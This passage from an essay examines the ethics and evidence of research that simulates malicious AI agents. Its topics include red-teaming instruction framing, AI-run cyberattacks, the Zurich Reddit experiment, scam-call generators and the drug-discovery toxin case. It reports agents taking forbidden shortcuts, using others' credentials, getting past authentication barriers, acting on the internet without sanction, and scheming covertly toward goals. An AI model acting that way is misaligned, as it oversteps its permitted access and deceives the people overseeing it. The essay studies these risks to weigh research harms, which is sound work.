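Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran that kind of comparison, giving ten models seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's computing credits without the required permission. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. That total includes two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases.

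The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Telling the agent that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the honest route, so that the agent could finish the task only by taking the shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This somewhat weakens the objection to Irregular's experiment, because the MegaCorp agents had all run into a barrier, which may have mattered more than the talk of urgency.

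But urgency is only one kind of encouragement. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 settings and collected more than 600,000 samples. Giving the agent a goal, telling it to act independently or to consult people, and explicitly telling it to avoid behaviour its users would disapprove of had some of the largest effects on whether it behaved that way.

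The results in *SchemeArena* (2026) suggest the same conclusion. The study tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, with and without pressure and with and without an explicit long-term goal. Adding the goal raised the rate of scheming to between 74 and 81 percent in the four models tested. Those rates are far above 5.1 percent, although the two studies count different things in different settings.

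Telling an agent to find creative ways around obstacles is closer to encouraging independence than to reminding it that the work is important. The wording therefore probably contributed to what happened at MegaCorp, though nobody knows how much. The objection succeeds against the claim that agents will attack their employer's systems whatever their instructions. It weakens Irregular's practical warning much less, because the warning still applies to any firm that writes the same encouragement into its own agents' instructions.

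Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the way researchers build such tests can also produce false explanations. Their own first versions typically showed no misbehaviour at all, so they had to adjust the settings until some appeared. Suppose a model faces replacement in a test scenario, and a researcher keeps adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If the researcher then removes the threat of replacement and sees less misbehaviour, they might conclude that the threat had caused it. But some decline was likely anyway, because the adjustments had selected a version that happened to score high for misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

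Irregular says its three scenarios "exhibited emergent offensive behavior" but doesn't say how many others it tried. It also points to two similar cases outside the laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met an authentication barrier and found another way to gain full control of the machine. In a separate case, a model used credentials that it had identified as someone else's. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but nobody had adjusted the settings to produce them.

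An agent assigned to play an attacker can also reveal a tendency if it goes beyond the assignment. In British government tests described by Scientific American, agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. An attack on the permitted target would have shown only capability, but the agents chose to attack elsewhere without being assigned to, which is evidence of a tendency.

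### Who wrote the villain's part

If instructions can change what an office agent does, they can also change how well another agent plays a malicious role. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied this effect in red teaming generally. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. They ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words.

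People and agents also received different kinds of instructions. Agents were typically given a role and a goal first, and were often told that no ethical constraints applied. People were usually told the purpose of the exercise first, and were often given a list of things they must not do. A comparison of human and automated red teams is therefore partly a comparison of how they were briefed.

Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) and three levels of detail, which made 45 variants. One model wrote 100 attacks from each variant and aimed them at five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This produced 22,500 attacks, and another model scored the 20,812 usable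 results. The attack method stayed the same throughout.

Attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named only a broad type of harm, 16.1 percent when they named a narrower category, and 17.3 percent when they added a specific example of that category. The rise from 16.1 to 17.3 percent came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two types, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. Physical harm attacks on one well-guarded target succeeded much less often with more specific instructions, perhaps because a precise request is easier to recognise as dangerous.

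Attacks succeeded 18 percent of the time with short instructions, 19.2 percent with long ones and 14.9 percent with medium-length ones. Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Defining harm seemed to lower the success rate, which was 15.1 percent with a definition and 18.7 percent without one. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

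The figures for examples and definitions need some care. Either all the variants of an original had examples or none did, so the figures compare a handful of documents that come from different organisations and differ in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this. They directly controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail, and the level of detail changed the overall rate by about two points.

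By one estimate, the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. But all five main targets came from two developers, and a more varied set might have made the choice of target look more important. The measured properties of the instructions explained about 6 percent of the variation in results. That is enough to reorder a close ranking of models, but it doesn't justify the claim that instructions "dramatically" affect what testers find.

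The experiment used a single attacking model, so applying its lesson to teams is an inference, though other results support it. For example, the DeepSeek pairs that Ying and colleagues tested completed far more hazardous tasks under some instructions than under others. A team may well be more sensitive to wording than a single agent, because researchers must write more roles and each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's instructions.

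The behavior of a simulated malicious team depends partly on who writes its roles. A researcher who is good at writing villains will get a more dangerous team from the same model than a colleague who writes flat ones, and a reader who sees only the success rate will credit the difference to the model. Low success rates are just as ambiguous, because a team may fail at fraud when its roles are poorly written. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never asked for.

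Researchers can reduce this dependence by running several versions of each role, preferably written by different people. For the collusion study, one version could leave out the instruction to avoid detection after a ban. If the surviving agents still learned to pass as honest users, the evasion would be evidence about the model. If they carried on as before, the evasion in the original study would be attributable to the instruction.

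## The argument for simulating misuse, premise by premise

Simulated malicious teams can suggest hypotheses about crime, but they don't forecast it, and they may leave behind material that a real criminal could use. Researchers who build them anyway need an argument. Ethics statements usually contain pieces of one, and the pieces fit together into five premises:

1. Criminals and states already use agents, or soon will.
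2. Tests of single models don't reveal how a team will behave.
3. Defenders use what the simulations find.
4. No less dangerous method would answer the same question.
5. The research prevents more harm than it adds.

Evidence for one of these premises can weaken another. Good evidence that criminals already run teams of agents makes it more likely that one more team would add little harm. But it also means there are real cases to study, which makes a simulation less necessary.

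### Criminals and states already use agents, or soon will

AI companies' own threat reports support this premise well. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers criminals who used the company's coding agent for extortion, North Korean workers who used AI to get jobs fraudulently, and a seller of AI-generated ransomware. The extortion campaign targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

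A year later, agents were doing more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, often through several agents working together. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another operation, criminals took login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

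Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, mention two more cases from July 2026. In one, a language model carried out a ransomware operation entirely by itself, which they call the first such case on record. In the other, attackers used open-source agent software to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

The premise requires only that some criminals and states use agents, so a few real cases are enough to establish it. Anthropic's 2026 report is a poor guide to how common such operations are, because Anthropic sees only its own customers, chooses which cases to publish and says that the cases in the report aren't typical misuse. Sceptics can also fairly object that Anthropic sells the models and that outsiders can't check the cases.

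A better objection is that the documented crimes don't look much like many of the simulations. Most of the detailed cases are break-ins directed by a person, so they support simulations of network intruders far better than simulations of a town with a hundred inhabitants and ten swindlers. There is less evidence for fraud and propaganda, but the 2026 report includes a network of fake dating apps, and Happe and colleagues cite an influence operation from 2025 that ran about 100 fake social media accounts. Researchers who simulate a self-organising gang of swindlers are mostly relying on the words "or soon will". That forecast is reasonable given how quickly attackers adopted agents for hacking, but the researchers should present it as a forecast.

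### Tests of single models don't reveal how a team will behave

To support this premise, researchers need only show that someone who had tested the models one at a time would have made bad predictions about the team. They don't need to show that teams do more harm than single agents, which is a stronger claim and easy to confuse with this one. The evidence for that claim is weak, as the studies that followed *Evil Geniuses* showed.

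Ying and colleagues' results suggest that testing agents alone can misjudge how dangerous they are together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have ranked as slightly more dangerous than Qwen3-Max in a test of single agents, but in pairs Qwen completed far more of the hazardous tasks. The pressure on the pairs may explain part of that reversal. The collusion study is a cleaner example, because much of the damage depended on the swindlers' private channel, which a test of one agent would not include.

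But unpredictability counts against simulations too. If a team's behaviour changes with its instructions, scaffold and model, researchers who test their own team may learn little about one that criminals have built differently. A company that wants to know how its own agents behave together can avoid this problem by testing those exact agents, but researchers can't test a criminal team whose design they don't know.

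Researchers can, however, look for results that hold across different teams. If banning suspicious accounts stopped most of the fraud whichever model and roles they used, a platform would have some reason to expect the ban to work against a new gang. The premise justifies testing teams, but it also means researchers should test several of them, which few have done.

### Defenders use what simulations find

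Offensive testing with AI can help defenders. Happe and colleagues cite the browser maker Mozilla, which made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was responsible for 271 of the fixes in a single release. Human red teams have also had quick results. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day, after CAISI, a US government testing centre, found them.

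In both cases the testers found a specific fault in a product and told somebody who could fix it. A simulated team of scammers usually produces a more general finding, such as that monitoring accounts works better than labelling posts. No single company is responsible for fixing that problem, as Mozilla is for fixing Firefox. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a simulated malicious team led a company to change a model or a filter, or a government to change a policy. Some cases may be hidden, because companies rarely explain why they changed a filter, but the premise that defenders act on these findings still needs some evidence.

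Some researchers have at least built and tested a defence. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used a team of agents called ROME to rewrite 100 records of dangerous behaviour by AI agents into 300 test cases where the danger was harder to notice. They then gave the models judging these cases similar examples, with the reasoning worked out, before asking for a verdict. On cases where technical language hid the risk, GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, rose from 31.5 to 67.9 out of 100.

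That is real progress towards a benefit, although GPT-4o is an old model and the paper reports no deployment. Zhang and Zhu themselves call the method a judgement aid, not a safety guarantee. Still, they have done more than is usual. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents and found that only 31 percent offered defenders any countermeasures, most of them generic.

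It is clearer how findings from real crimes can lead to a defence. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each of the operations in its 2026 report. It could do this because the team that studied the attacks worked for the company that ran the model. Academic researchers could copy part of that arrangement by finding a platform or provider to work with before the study begins, agreeing with it on which results would be useful, and asking a year later what it has done with them.

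They would also need to ask whether the defender has time to act on the findings, since even a correct finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used in billions of devices, received a flood of AI-written security reports in 2025. The share of reports that described a real fault fell from about 15 percent to 5 percent, and the project stopped paying for reports. The reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending several hours a day on good ones.

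### No less dangerous method would answer the question

The easiest alternative to simulation is to reason from theory. A platform can conclude without running a simulation that swindlers who share information will probably do better than swindlers who don't. But theory can't show how large that effect is or reveal effects that nobody thought of, and a simulation can. Its estimates of size are less useful than they look, because they depend so much on which model plays the victim. The chance of finding an unexpected effect is a more convincing reason to simulate.

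Past incidents show how real criminals and victims behave when money is at stake. But investigators see only the operations that someone caught. They also can't rerun a crime with one condition changed, so they may never learn whether, for example, a gang's private channel affected the outcome. Simulations may be most useful for answering questions like this when a real case raises them.

Human red teams are safer in one important respect, because they don't leave behind an automated attacker that anyone can copy. But they are a poor substitute for simulated AI attackers when the question is about something specific to machines. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2025) compared language models with a professional tester on practice computers. The models issued more commands than the human and often repeated nearly the same one. Defenders might use these patterns to tell an AI intruder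 from a human, and a purely human exercise would not have revealed them.

Field experiments are the hardest alternative to dismiss because they can measure how people respond, which experiments with simulated victims can't. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

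The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and neither the users nor the moderators knew about the study until it was over. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning before the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The team later decided not to publish.

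The researchers argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known they were talking to a machine, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about the method, because a warning at the top of each comment would have spoiled the experiment. The participants were also human, as far as anyone knows, so no one can dismiss the result as an artefact of easily persuaded software.

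But deceiving them wasn't the only way to find out. OpenAI had already measured persuasion by having models reply to old posts from the same forum and asking human evaluators to compare those replies with ones by real users. This is less realistic, because the evaluators aren't defending their own opinions. Researchers could recover some of the realism by recruiting people who agree in advance to some deception over the next few months, without knowing when it will happen. The Zurich team treated the loss of realism as decisive, but it gave up the consent of every participant for a measurement that was only somewhat better.

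People who simulate misuse sometimes cite the Zurich experiment as proof that simulation is the responsible option. Simulation is more responsible toward the people who would otherwise have been deceived, but it can't show whether they would have changed their minds, so researchers who use it are answering a different question. It also moves the risk from people in the experiment to strangers who may later encounter something the simulation produced, and who haven't consented either.

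Researchers often overlook another alternative: simulating a crime that would be less useful to real criminals. To study whether agents can coordinate without a monitor noticing, for example, they could have the agents work together to sneak a harmless code word past it. The researchers would learn about the coordination and the monitor without producing a script for fraud. Premise 4 fails for any study that could have made such a substitution without losing its result.

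### Testing whole institutions

Some researchers propose extending these simulations from AI systems to society. Teams of agents would attack simulated versions of elections, scientific peer review, fact-checking and networks of trust, and the researchers would measure how long each keeps working. A peer-review test, for example, might pit agents that fabricate citations and review one another's papers against agents that check the citations.

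Societies usually learn how well a voting rule withstands organised sabotage by using it. Simulating malicious agents could let designers test the rule first, as engineers test a bridge's design before traffic crosses it. An institution is also supposed to work whoever takes part, so testing a single participant can't establish that it does. If a reform made the simulated institution fail under light pressure, its designers would have reason to reconsider it before trying it on people.

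In a pilot version, ten agents made joint investment decisions over 30 rounds. Some were told to waste the group's resources while appearing reasonable. The researchers compared direct voting, elected representatives and a system in which voters could delegate their votes, and they varied the share of saboteurs from none to 90 percent. The institutions broke down only when there were very many saboteurs, but the saboteurs kept drifting back into cooperation despite their orders. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that models are hard to keep in a malicious role than that democratic institutions can withstand sabotage.

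The pilot was well designed to limit danger. It's hard to see how a record of agents voting for bad imaginary investments could help a real saboteur. Its designers want stronger saboteurs, though, and they acknowledge that agents skilled at forming coalitions and deceiving institutions would be dangerous outside the laboratory. The more realistic the test becomes, the less safe it is to assume that it's harmless, so it makes sense to begin with toy versions and ask for a better justification at each step towards realism.

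### The research prevents more harm than it adds

The last premise compares two expected harms. In symbols, a study is worth doing only if

*d* × *P* > *m* × *A*

Here *d* is the chance that defenders adopt a protection because of the study, and *P* is the harm the protection prevents. On the right side, *m* is the chance that attackers use something from the study, and *A* is the extra harm they do as a result. Any harm the experiment does directly, as in Zurich, also belongs on that side.

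The words "because of" and "without it" limit the count to the difference the study makes. If platforms would have found the same defence six months later, the study's benefit is six months of protection. If swindlers could already do everything the published team does, *A* is close to zero. The same test applies to defenders and attackers, but researchers tend to apply it only to the attackers.

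In this invented example, a certain kind of fraud costs the users of several platforms $100 million a year. Researchers simulate a gang that commits it, find a way to detect such gangs, and publish everything, including the gang's scripts.

| Outcome in the invented example | Chance | Yearly effect if it happens | Expected yearly effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms adopt the detector because of the study | 20% | $10 million prevented | $2 million prevented |
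| Swindlers use the scripts to do extra harm | 10% | $5 million added | $0.5 million added |

On these figures the study is worth doing, because its benefit is $2 million and its added harm is $0.5 million. But nobody would know the chances of misuse and adoption precisely, so it is useful to vary them one at a time. If the chance of misuse were anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, the added harm would be between $0.1 million and $1 million, and the study would still do more good than harm. If the chance of adoption were anywhere from 1 to 40 percent, the benefit would be between $0.1 million and $4 million, and the study would do more harm than good whenever that chance was below 5 percent.

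So this example depends on whether defenders will use the result, which is also the premise with the least evidence. In their ethics statements, researchers write mostly about what attackers might do, but a signed commitment from one large platform to use the result could do more to settle the question.

The example also shows why running a study and publishing all of it are separate decisions. If the researchers gave the scripts only to the platforms, the chance of misuse might fall to 1 percent and the expected harm to $50,000. The study would then break even at a half-percent chance of adoption.

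For other crimes, the main unknown is how bad the worst misuse could be. Fraudsters can process only so many victims, but an attack on hospitals or a power grid has no similar limit. If the possible added harm were $500 million instead of $5 million and the other figures stayed the same, even a 1 percent chance of misuse would mean an expected loss of $5 million, which is more than the detector is worth at 40 percent adoption. An estimate of the average case is then of little help.

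Happe and colleagues argue that autonomous hacking agents favour attackers in the short term, because attacking is cheap and defenders are already overstretched. This is a reason for pessimism about both sides of the inequality. They cite research that put the cost of attacking at about a thousandth of the cost of defending for one way of slipping flaws into software. Their concern about the general direction of the technology is serious, but it doesn't show that every study is unjustified. Firefox, for example, has many users, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. Still, given their argument, researchers can't assume by default that defenders will benefit and leave critics to prove the harm.

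### What ethics statements offer instead

Few ethics statements attempt this comparison. Most rely on a handful of stock sentences, some of which sound like arguments but aren't.

"Attackers have this already" is an argument because it gives a checkable reason to think that *A* is small. *LLMs as Hackers*, first released as a preprint in 2023, uses a form of this argument. The version accepted in October 2025 says that darknet operators already use language models, so "we cannot contain their threat anymore", and then announces the release of the benchmarks, the attack software and the recorded runs.

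The premise that criminals already had "this" conflicts with an earlier part of the same paper. There, the researchers list the products then on sale to criminals, which were chatbots advertised for writing scams and malicious code. They note that nobody could verify the sellers' claims, and that they knew of no autonomous hacking tool on the darknet, which is the kind of tool they were releasing.

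The argument has since become stronger. Anthropic reported in 2026 that freely available frameworks reproduce much of the software that a suspected state-sponsored group had used the year before. Researchers who publish another ordinary framework can therefore reasonably claim that it adds little. That claim is harder to defend for a better framework, and most papers are written to show that their method is better. Researchers who report outperforming every earlier attack, then write in their ethics statement that attackers have nothing to gain, need to explain how both can be true.

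A related justification holds that the prototype is too weak to be dangerous. *LLMs as Hackers* says this about the models people could then run on their own computers. The claim could be checked, but it soon became outdated. Happe and colleagues now consider the general argument weakened, and one of their examples is Happe and Cito's own hacking tool, Cochise, which improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. A scaffold that is harmless when published stays online and may become dangerous as models improve.

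The premise "Obscurity does not protect" is based on a lesson from cryptography, where engineers learned not to trust a system whose security depends on keeping its design secret. That is a good rule for designing secure systems, but it doesn't imply that publishing new attack methods is harmless, especially when the vulnerable systems will take months to replace.

In their ethics statement for ROME, Zhang and Zhu write that "security through obscurity is insufficient for AI safety". This is easy to accept, but secrecy can still help by delaying attackers. Their stronger argument is that open test cases let people repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. That predicts that defenders will be faster than criminals, and their own tested defence gives the prediction a little support. They also plan to release the material under a licence that forbids malicious use, which may deter a careless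 company but is unlikely to stop a criminal.

The argument's conclusion, that the benefits outweigh the risks, is only as strong as the comparison behind it. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) describe software that designs systems for attacking language models and improves them over several generations. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that this might make sophisticated attacks easier to develop. In the next paragraph, they state that the work's contribution "substantially outweighs its risks". In between, they estimate neither the benefits nor the risks, and they don't say who would use the results or what they would fix.

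Yuan and colleagues list demonstrating the value of evolutionary algorithms for science as one benefit of their work. Even if it does demonstrate this, that doesn't justify building an attack system, because other researchers had already used similar methods on mathematics and programming problems. Earlier and broader safety testing is a benefit that does depend on attacking models. Yuan and colleagues could have supported it by naming a developer who intended to use their system, or by showing that a model became safer after training on what it found. Instead, they plan to release the code and the best attack systems to everyone. They don't compare the harms with the benefits, and this omission is common. Only four of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit explicitly weighed the two and stated a decision.

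## What the research can give to attackers, and who answers for it

A simulation of wrongdoing can help real wrongdoers in several ways, some much more useful than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information may do harm or help someone do it.

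The restriction to true information affects which simulation outputs count as hazards. A fraud script consists mostly of lies, but the claim that it persuades people may be true, and that would be useful to a swindler. A plan that looks clever but wouldn't work is not a hazard in this sense, though the researchers who publish it may not know whether it would work.

### What a simulation can leak

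Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is dangerous detail, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea from which a well-prepared person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out something already known, which spares an adversary a long search through possible ways of doing harm. A template hazard is a pattern that others can copy, such as the way a firm organises its work.

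Research that simulates a malicious team can leak the idea that a crime is possible, a finished plan for it, the scaffold that ran the team, and a record of the approaches that failed. For most crimes, the scaffold probably helps an attacker most. It can produce as many plans as its user wants, including plans against targets the researchers never considered, and the user doesn't have to understand how it works. It is also a template that shows which roles to create and which agent should report to which.

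The record of failures is probably the next most useful thing to attackers. A team may need hundreds of runs to find a few approaches that work, and anyone who reads the full log can skip the ones that failed. This helps competent attackers most, since they have their own tools and mainly want to know which approaches to rule out. Researchers can easily overlook the danger because nothing in that part of the log worked. But the record goes out of date quickly, because an approach that failed against last year's filter may succeed against this year's.

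A finished plan is ready to use but narrow. A phone scam script, for example, depends on one pretext, and banks can warn customers once they have seen it. Scammers also have plenty of scripts already.

The idea for an attack is usually the least useful thing that research can give attackers, because criminals rarely lack ideas. In the abuse reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed, attackers used language models mainly to speed up work they already did, and rarely for new kinds of attack. But there are exceptions, and Bostrom points out that just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one.

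The order can also change with the crime. If one success would be catastrophic and the plan is the hard part, the plan is more useful to an attacker than any general-purpose software. Weapons design is an example, and in 2022 a drug company had to decide how much to publish about it.

### The drug-discovery experiment

A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse AI drug discovery. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had the company's model search for toxic molecules, which it normally tried to avoid. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the model produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could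 be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that nobody made any of the molecules. The experiment used one model running overnight rather than a team of agents, but the researchers faced the same decision about what to release.

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the general idea and the outcome. They withheld the details of their approach from readers but made them available to the journal's reviewers. Ekins recalls in slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the conference's organisers approved the paper before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed details beyond those the authors had already cut. Publication took five months.

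The researchers put the list of molecules in an encrypted file on a computer with no internet connection, according to Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022). When White House staff asked for the data, Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. The researchers had also decided not to narrow down the list by computer or test any of the molecules. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to stop there, because once they could show that the threat existed, they were obliged not to take it further.

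So they published the idea but withheld the plan. Researchers disagree about how much the idea would help an attacker. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". She compared the list to the ingredients of a cake that only an outstanding chef could bake, and said that scientists who tried to make known chemicals more harmful had very often failed. The cancer researcher Elana Fertig thought, in Scientific American, that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of weapons. Both may be right, because a list shortens the search for a molecule, but that search may not be the hard part of making a weapon.

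The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-discovery model, but not that the molecules are really toxic. The hazard comes from the redirection, so keeping the list of molecules secret could remove only part of it. Ekins seems to have known this, since he told Radiolab that it was "bad enough" to publish an article on how to do it.

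The Economist, the BBC and the Washington Post covered the paper. Ekins spoke to the White House, to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls, and at a workshop of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Urbina had worried that they might "inspire instead of prevent", and the publicity could have done both. Ekins says publication got more people to engage with dual use, but he still asks whether the paper should have been published. He now recommends assessing the benefits and risks before starting such work, while researchers can still decide not to do it.

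### The scam calls

*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes software whose product is much easier to use. A single agent, rather than a team, writes complete telephone scams of five kinds: checks on medical insurance, prizes, threats from supposed officials, false job offers and invented government benefits. Five raters, who were not told which were which, compared 50 of its conversations with transcripts of 50 real scam calls. On a five-point scale, the software scored 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.6 and 3.9 for the real calls.

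The raters read text, and the "victims" in the software's conversations were simple scripted programs, so the scores measure only how convincing a call looks in writing. The real scripts scored slightly higher, which suggests that a scammer wouldn't get better ones from the software. The software would appeal to scammers because it can hold many more conversations than a room full of paid callers.

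Badhe lists several safeguards. The software could not place calls or reach live communication platforms, the experiment used no personal or financial data, and the invented users had no identifying details. These precautions are sensible, but they only protect people during the experiment. They don't prevent a reader from misusing the paper, which prints a full sample call in an appendix.

That sample probably gives scammers very little they don't already have, since the real calls used for comparison came from public recordings. The paper's description of how the software is built is probably more useful to them. But the sample, like the prompt in *Evil Geniuses*, isn't needed to support the results, and publishing it needs some justification even if the risk is small.

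The comparison of expected harms between the list of molecules and the telephone script depends on both how easy each is to use and how bad the worst outcome could be. The list could contribute to many deaths, but only after skilled people had done difficult laboratory work. Anyone with a telephone could use the script to rob households, one at a time. A researcher would worry too much about the script if they considered only ease of use, and would ignore it if they considered only the worst outcome.

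### Why the usual safeguards fail

A scaffold is harder to assess than a list or a script because what it produces isn't fixed in advance. Happe and colleagues examine this problem in penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. With older tools, a tester knew what actions the software could take, set the target, and needed some skill to use it. The researchers argue that agents have removed all three limits and are therefore "indeterminate" in behaviour, in impact and in who can use them.

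An agent may act differently each time it runs, so a reviewer can't check a complete list of its possible actions before release. An investigator can't fully rely on the agent's own account afterwards, because a language model may invent a reason for something it has already done.

The impact of an attack agent can't be determined in advance because the agent pursues a general goal with general tools. Someone who writes a program that exploits one flaw can tell the product's maker and wait for a fix. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems, and a teacher can't warn every company a student might attack. An agent may also follow hostile instructions it reads on a website and attack a target its user never chose.

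Finally, its users can't be known in advance, because the agent supplies much of the skill. Professional testers spend years in training, where they also learn the ethics of their trade. Someone who pays a few dollars to use a model can skip the training and the ethics, which leaves what the researchers call a "capability-ethics gap".

Older tools sometimes lacked one of these limits, but the remaining limits made up for it. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many unusual inputs, find unpredictable flaws, but they only report them, and running them used to take equipment that mostly defenders had. A network scanner can have disastrous effects on a power plant's delicate machinery, but few people can get near enough to use one there. Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made attacks, made it easy for more people to break into systems, but its attacks came from a curated set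 and a person chose the target.

There may be no effective safeguard against the misuse of AI agents. The maker of an unpredictable tool can't limit it to trained users if anyone can download it. Restricting what the tool can attack doesn't work for a general-purpose agent, which has no fixed list of targets. Happe and colleagues point out that requiring a person to approve each step protects against accidents by honest users, but a criminal will approve the attack.

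This account is convincing for tools that researchers have released, but it applies less well to software that stays in a laboratory. There, its makers can restore all three limits by watching every run, connecting the agents only to practice machines and giving access only to trained staff. Even after release, an imperfect safeguard can be worth having because getting around it takes time and effort. Happe and colleagues accept this in their advice to companies that make models.

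The argument is about hacking, but it applies at least as well to simulated scammers, because someone using such a scaffold can write the agents' roles in ordinary language and almost anyone with a phone could be a target.

### When somebody replaces the model

The scaffold's author also has no control over which model people use with it. Happe and colleagues imagine a careful toolmaker who builds a hacking agent with the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. Later, a user switches to a newer model, or the provider upgrades the existing one, and the new model is capable enough to get past the safeguards. The software can now do things it couldn't do at release, even though the toolmaker hasn't changed the code.

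Newer models can also make a prototype dangerous after it was released without safeguards because it hardly worked. Suppose a hacking agent succeeds in 2 of every 100 attempts when its author publishes it. If newer models improved it as much as they improved Cochise, by a factor of 16 to 25, it would succeed in 32 to 50 of every 100. An attacker would then need about two or three attempts for each success instead of about 50, without improving the scaffold.

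That sixteenfold figure is for one tool and comes from its own developers, so other scaffolds may gain much less. Because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, a tool must start at about 6 percent or lower to improve that much. Prototypes that look too weak to misuse therefore have the most room to improve.

When researchers claim that a prototype is too weak to be dangerous, their claim applies to the scaffold combined with the model they tested. But they usually publish only the scaffold, and attackers can later run it with a stronger model. The claim would be more useful if researchers tested the scaffold with an older and a newer model and reported how much the result changed. Happe and colleagues already recommend testing at least two models, to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

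The replacement could be a model running on the criminal's own computer, where no company can monitor it for misuse or cut off access. Until recently, autonomous hacking needed the strongest commercial models, which people reach through their makers' servers. But Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models that people can run on their own computers achieved competitive results.

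The researchers can reasonably reply that although a stronger model makes an old scaffold more dangerous, it also makes attackers less dependent on that scaffold. Models can now write much of this software themselves, and free frameworks already do similar work, so the researchers' own code may add little to what attackers could do without it, however dangerous the combination of model and scaffold has become. A scaffold might therefore never help attackers much, since it could be too weak when released and easy to replace by the time stronger models arrive.

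The danger lasts from when a new model is strong enough to make the scaffold work until attackers have something equally good. That period may never occur for a routine scaffold, but it could be long for an unusual design that solves a problem others haven't. A claim that the prototype is weak doesn't address this danger, so the researchers would also need to say how hard it would be to build an equivalent scaffold.

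### Responsibility along the chain

Suppose a gang takes a scaffold that university researchers released two years ago, runs it with a model that came out last month, and robs several hundred people. The gang is responsible, but the theft might not have happened without the researchers or the company that trained the model. Do they share responsibility?

Happe and colleagues consider distributed moral responsibility, an answer that the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016. Floridi was concerned with outcomes that build up from many separate interactions, none of them good or bad in itself. Under his proposal, everyone who helped cause such an outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though there can be reasons to override this. The researchers therefore couldn't excuse themselves by saying that they played only a small part.

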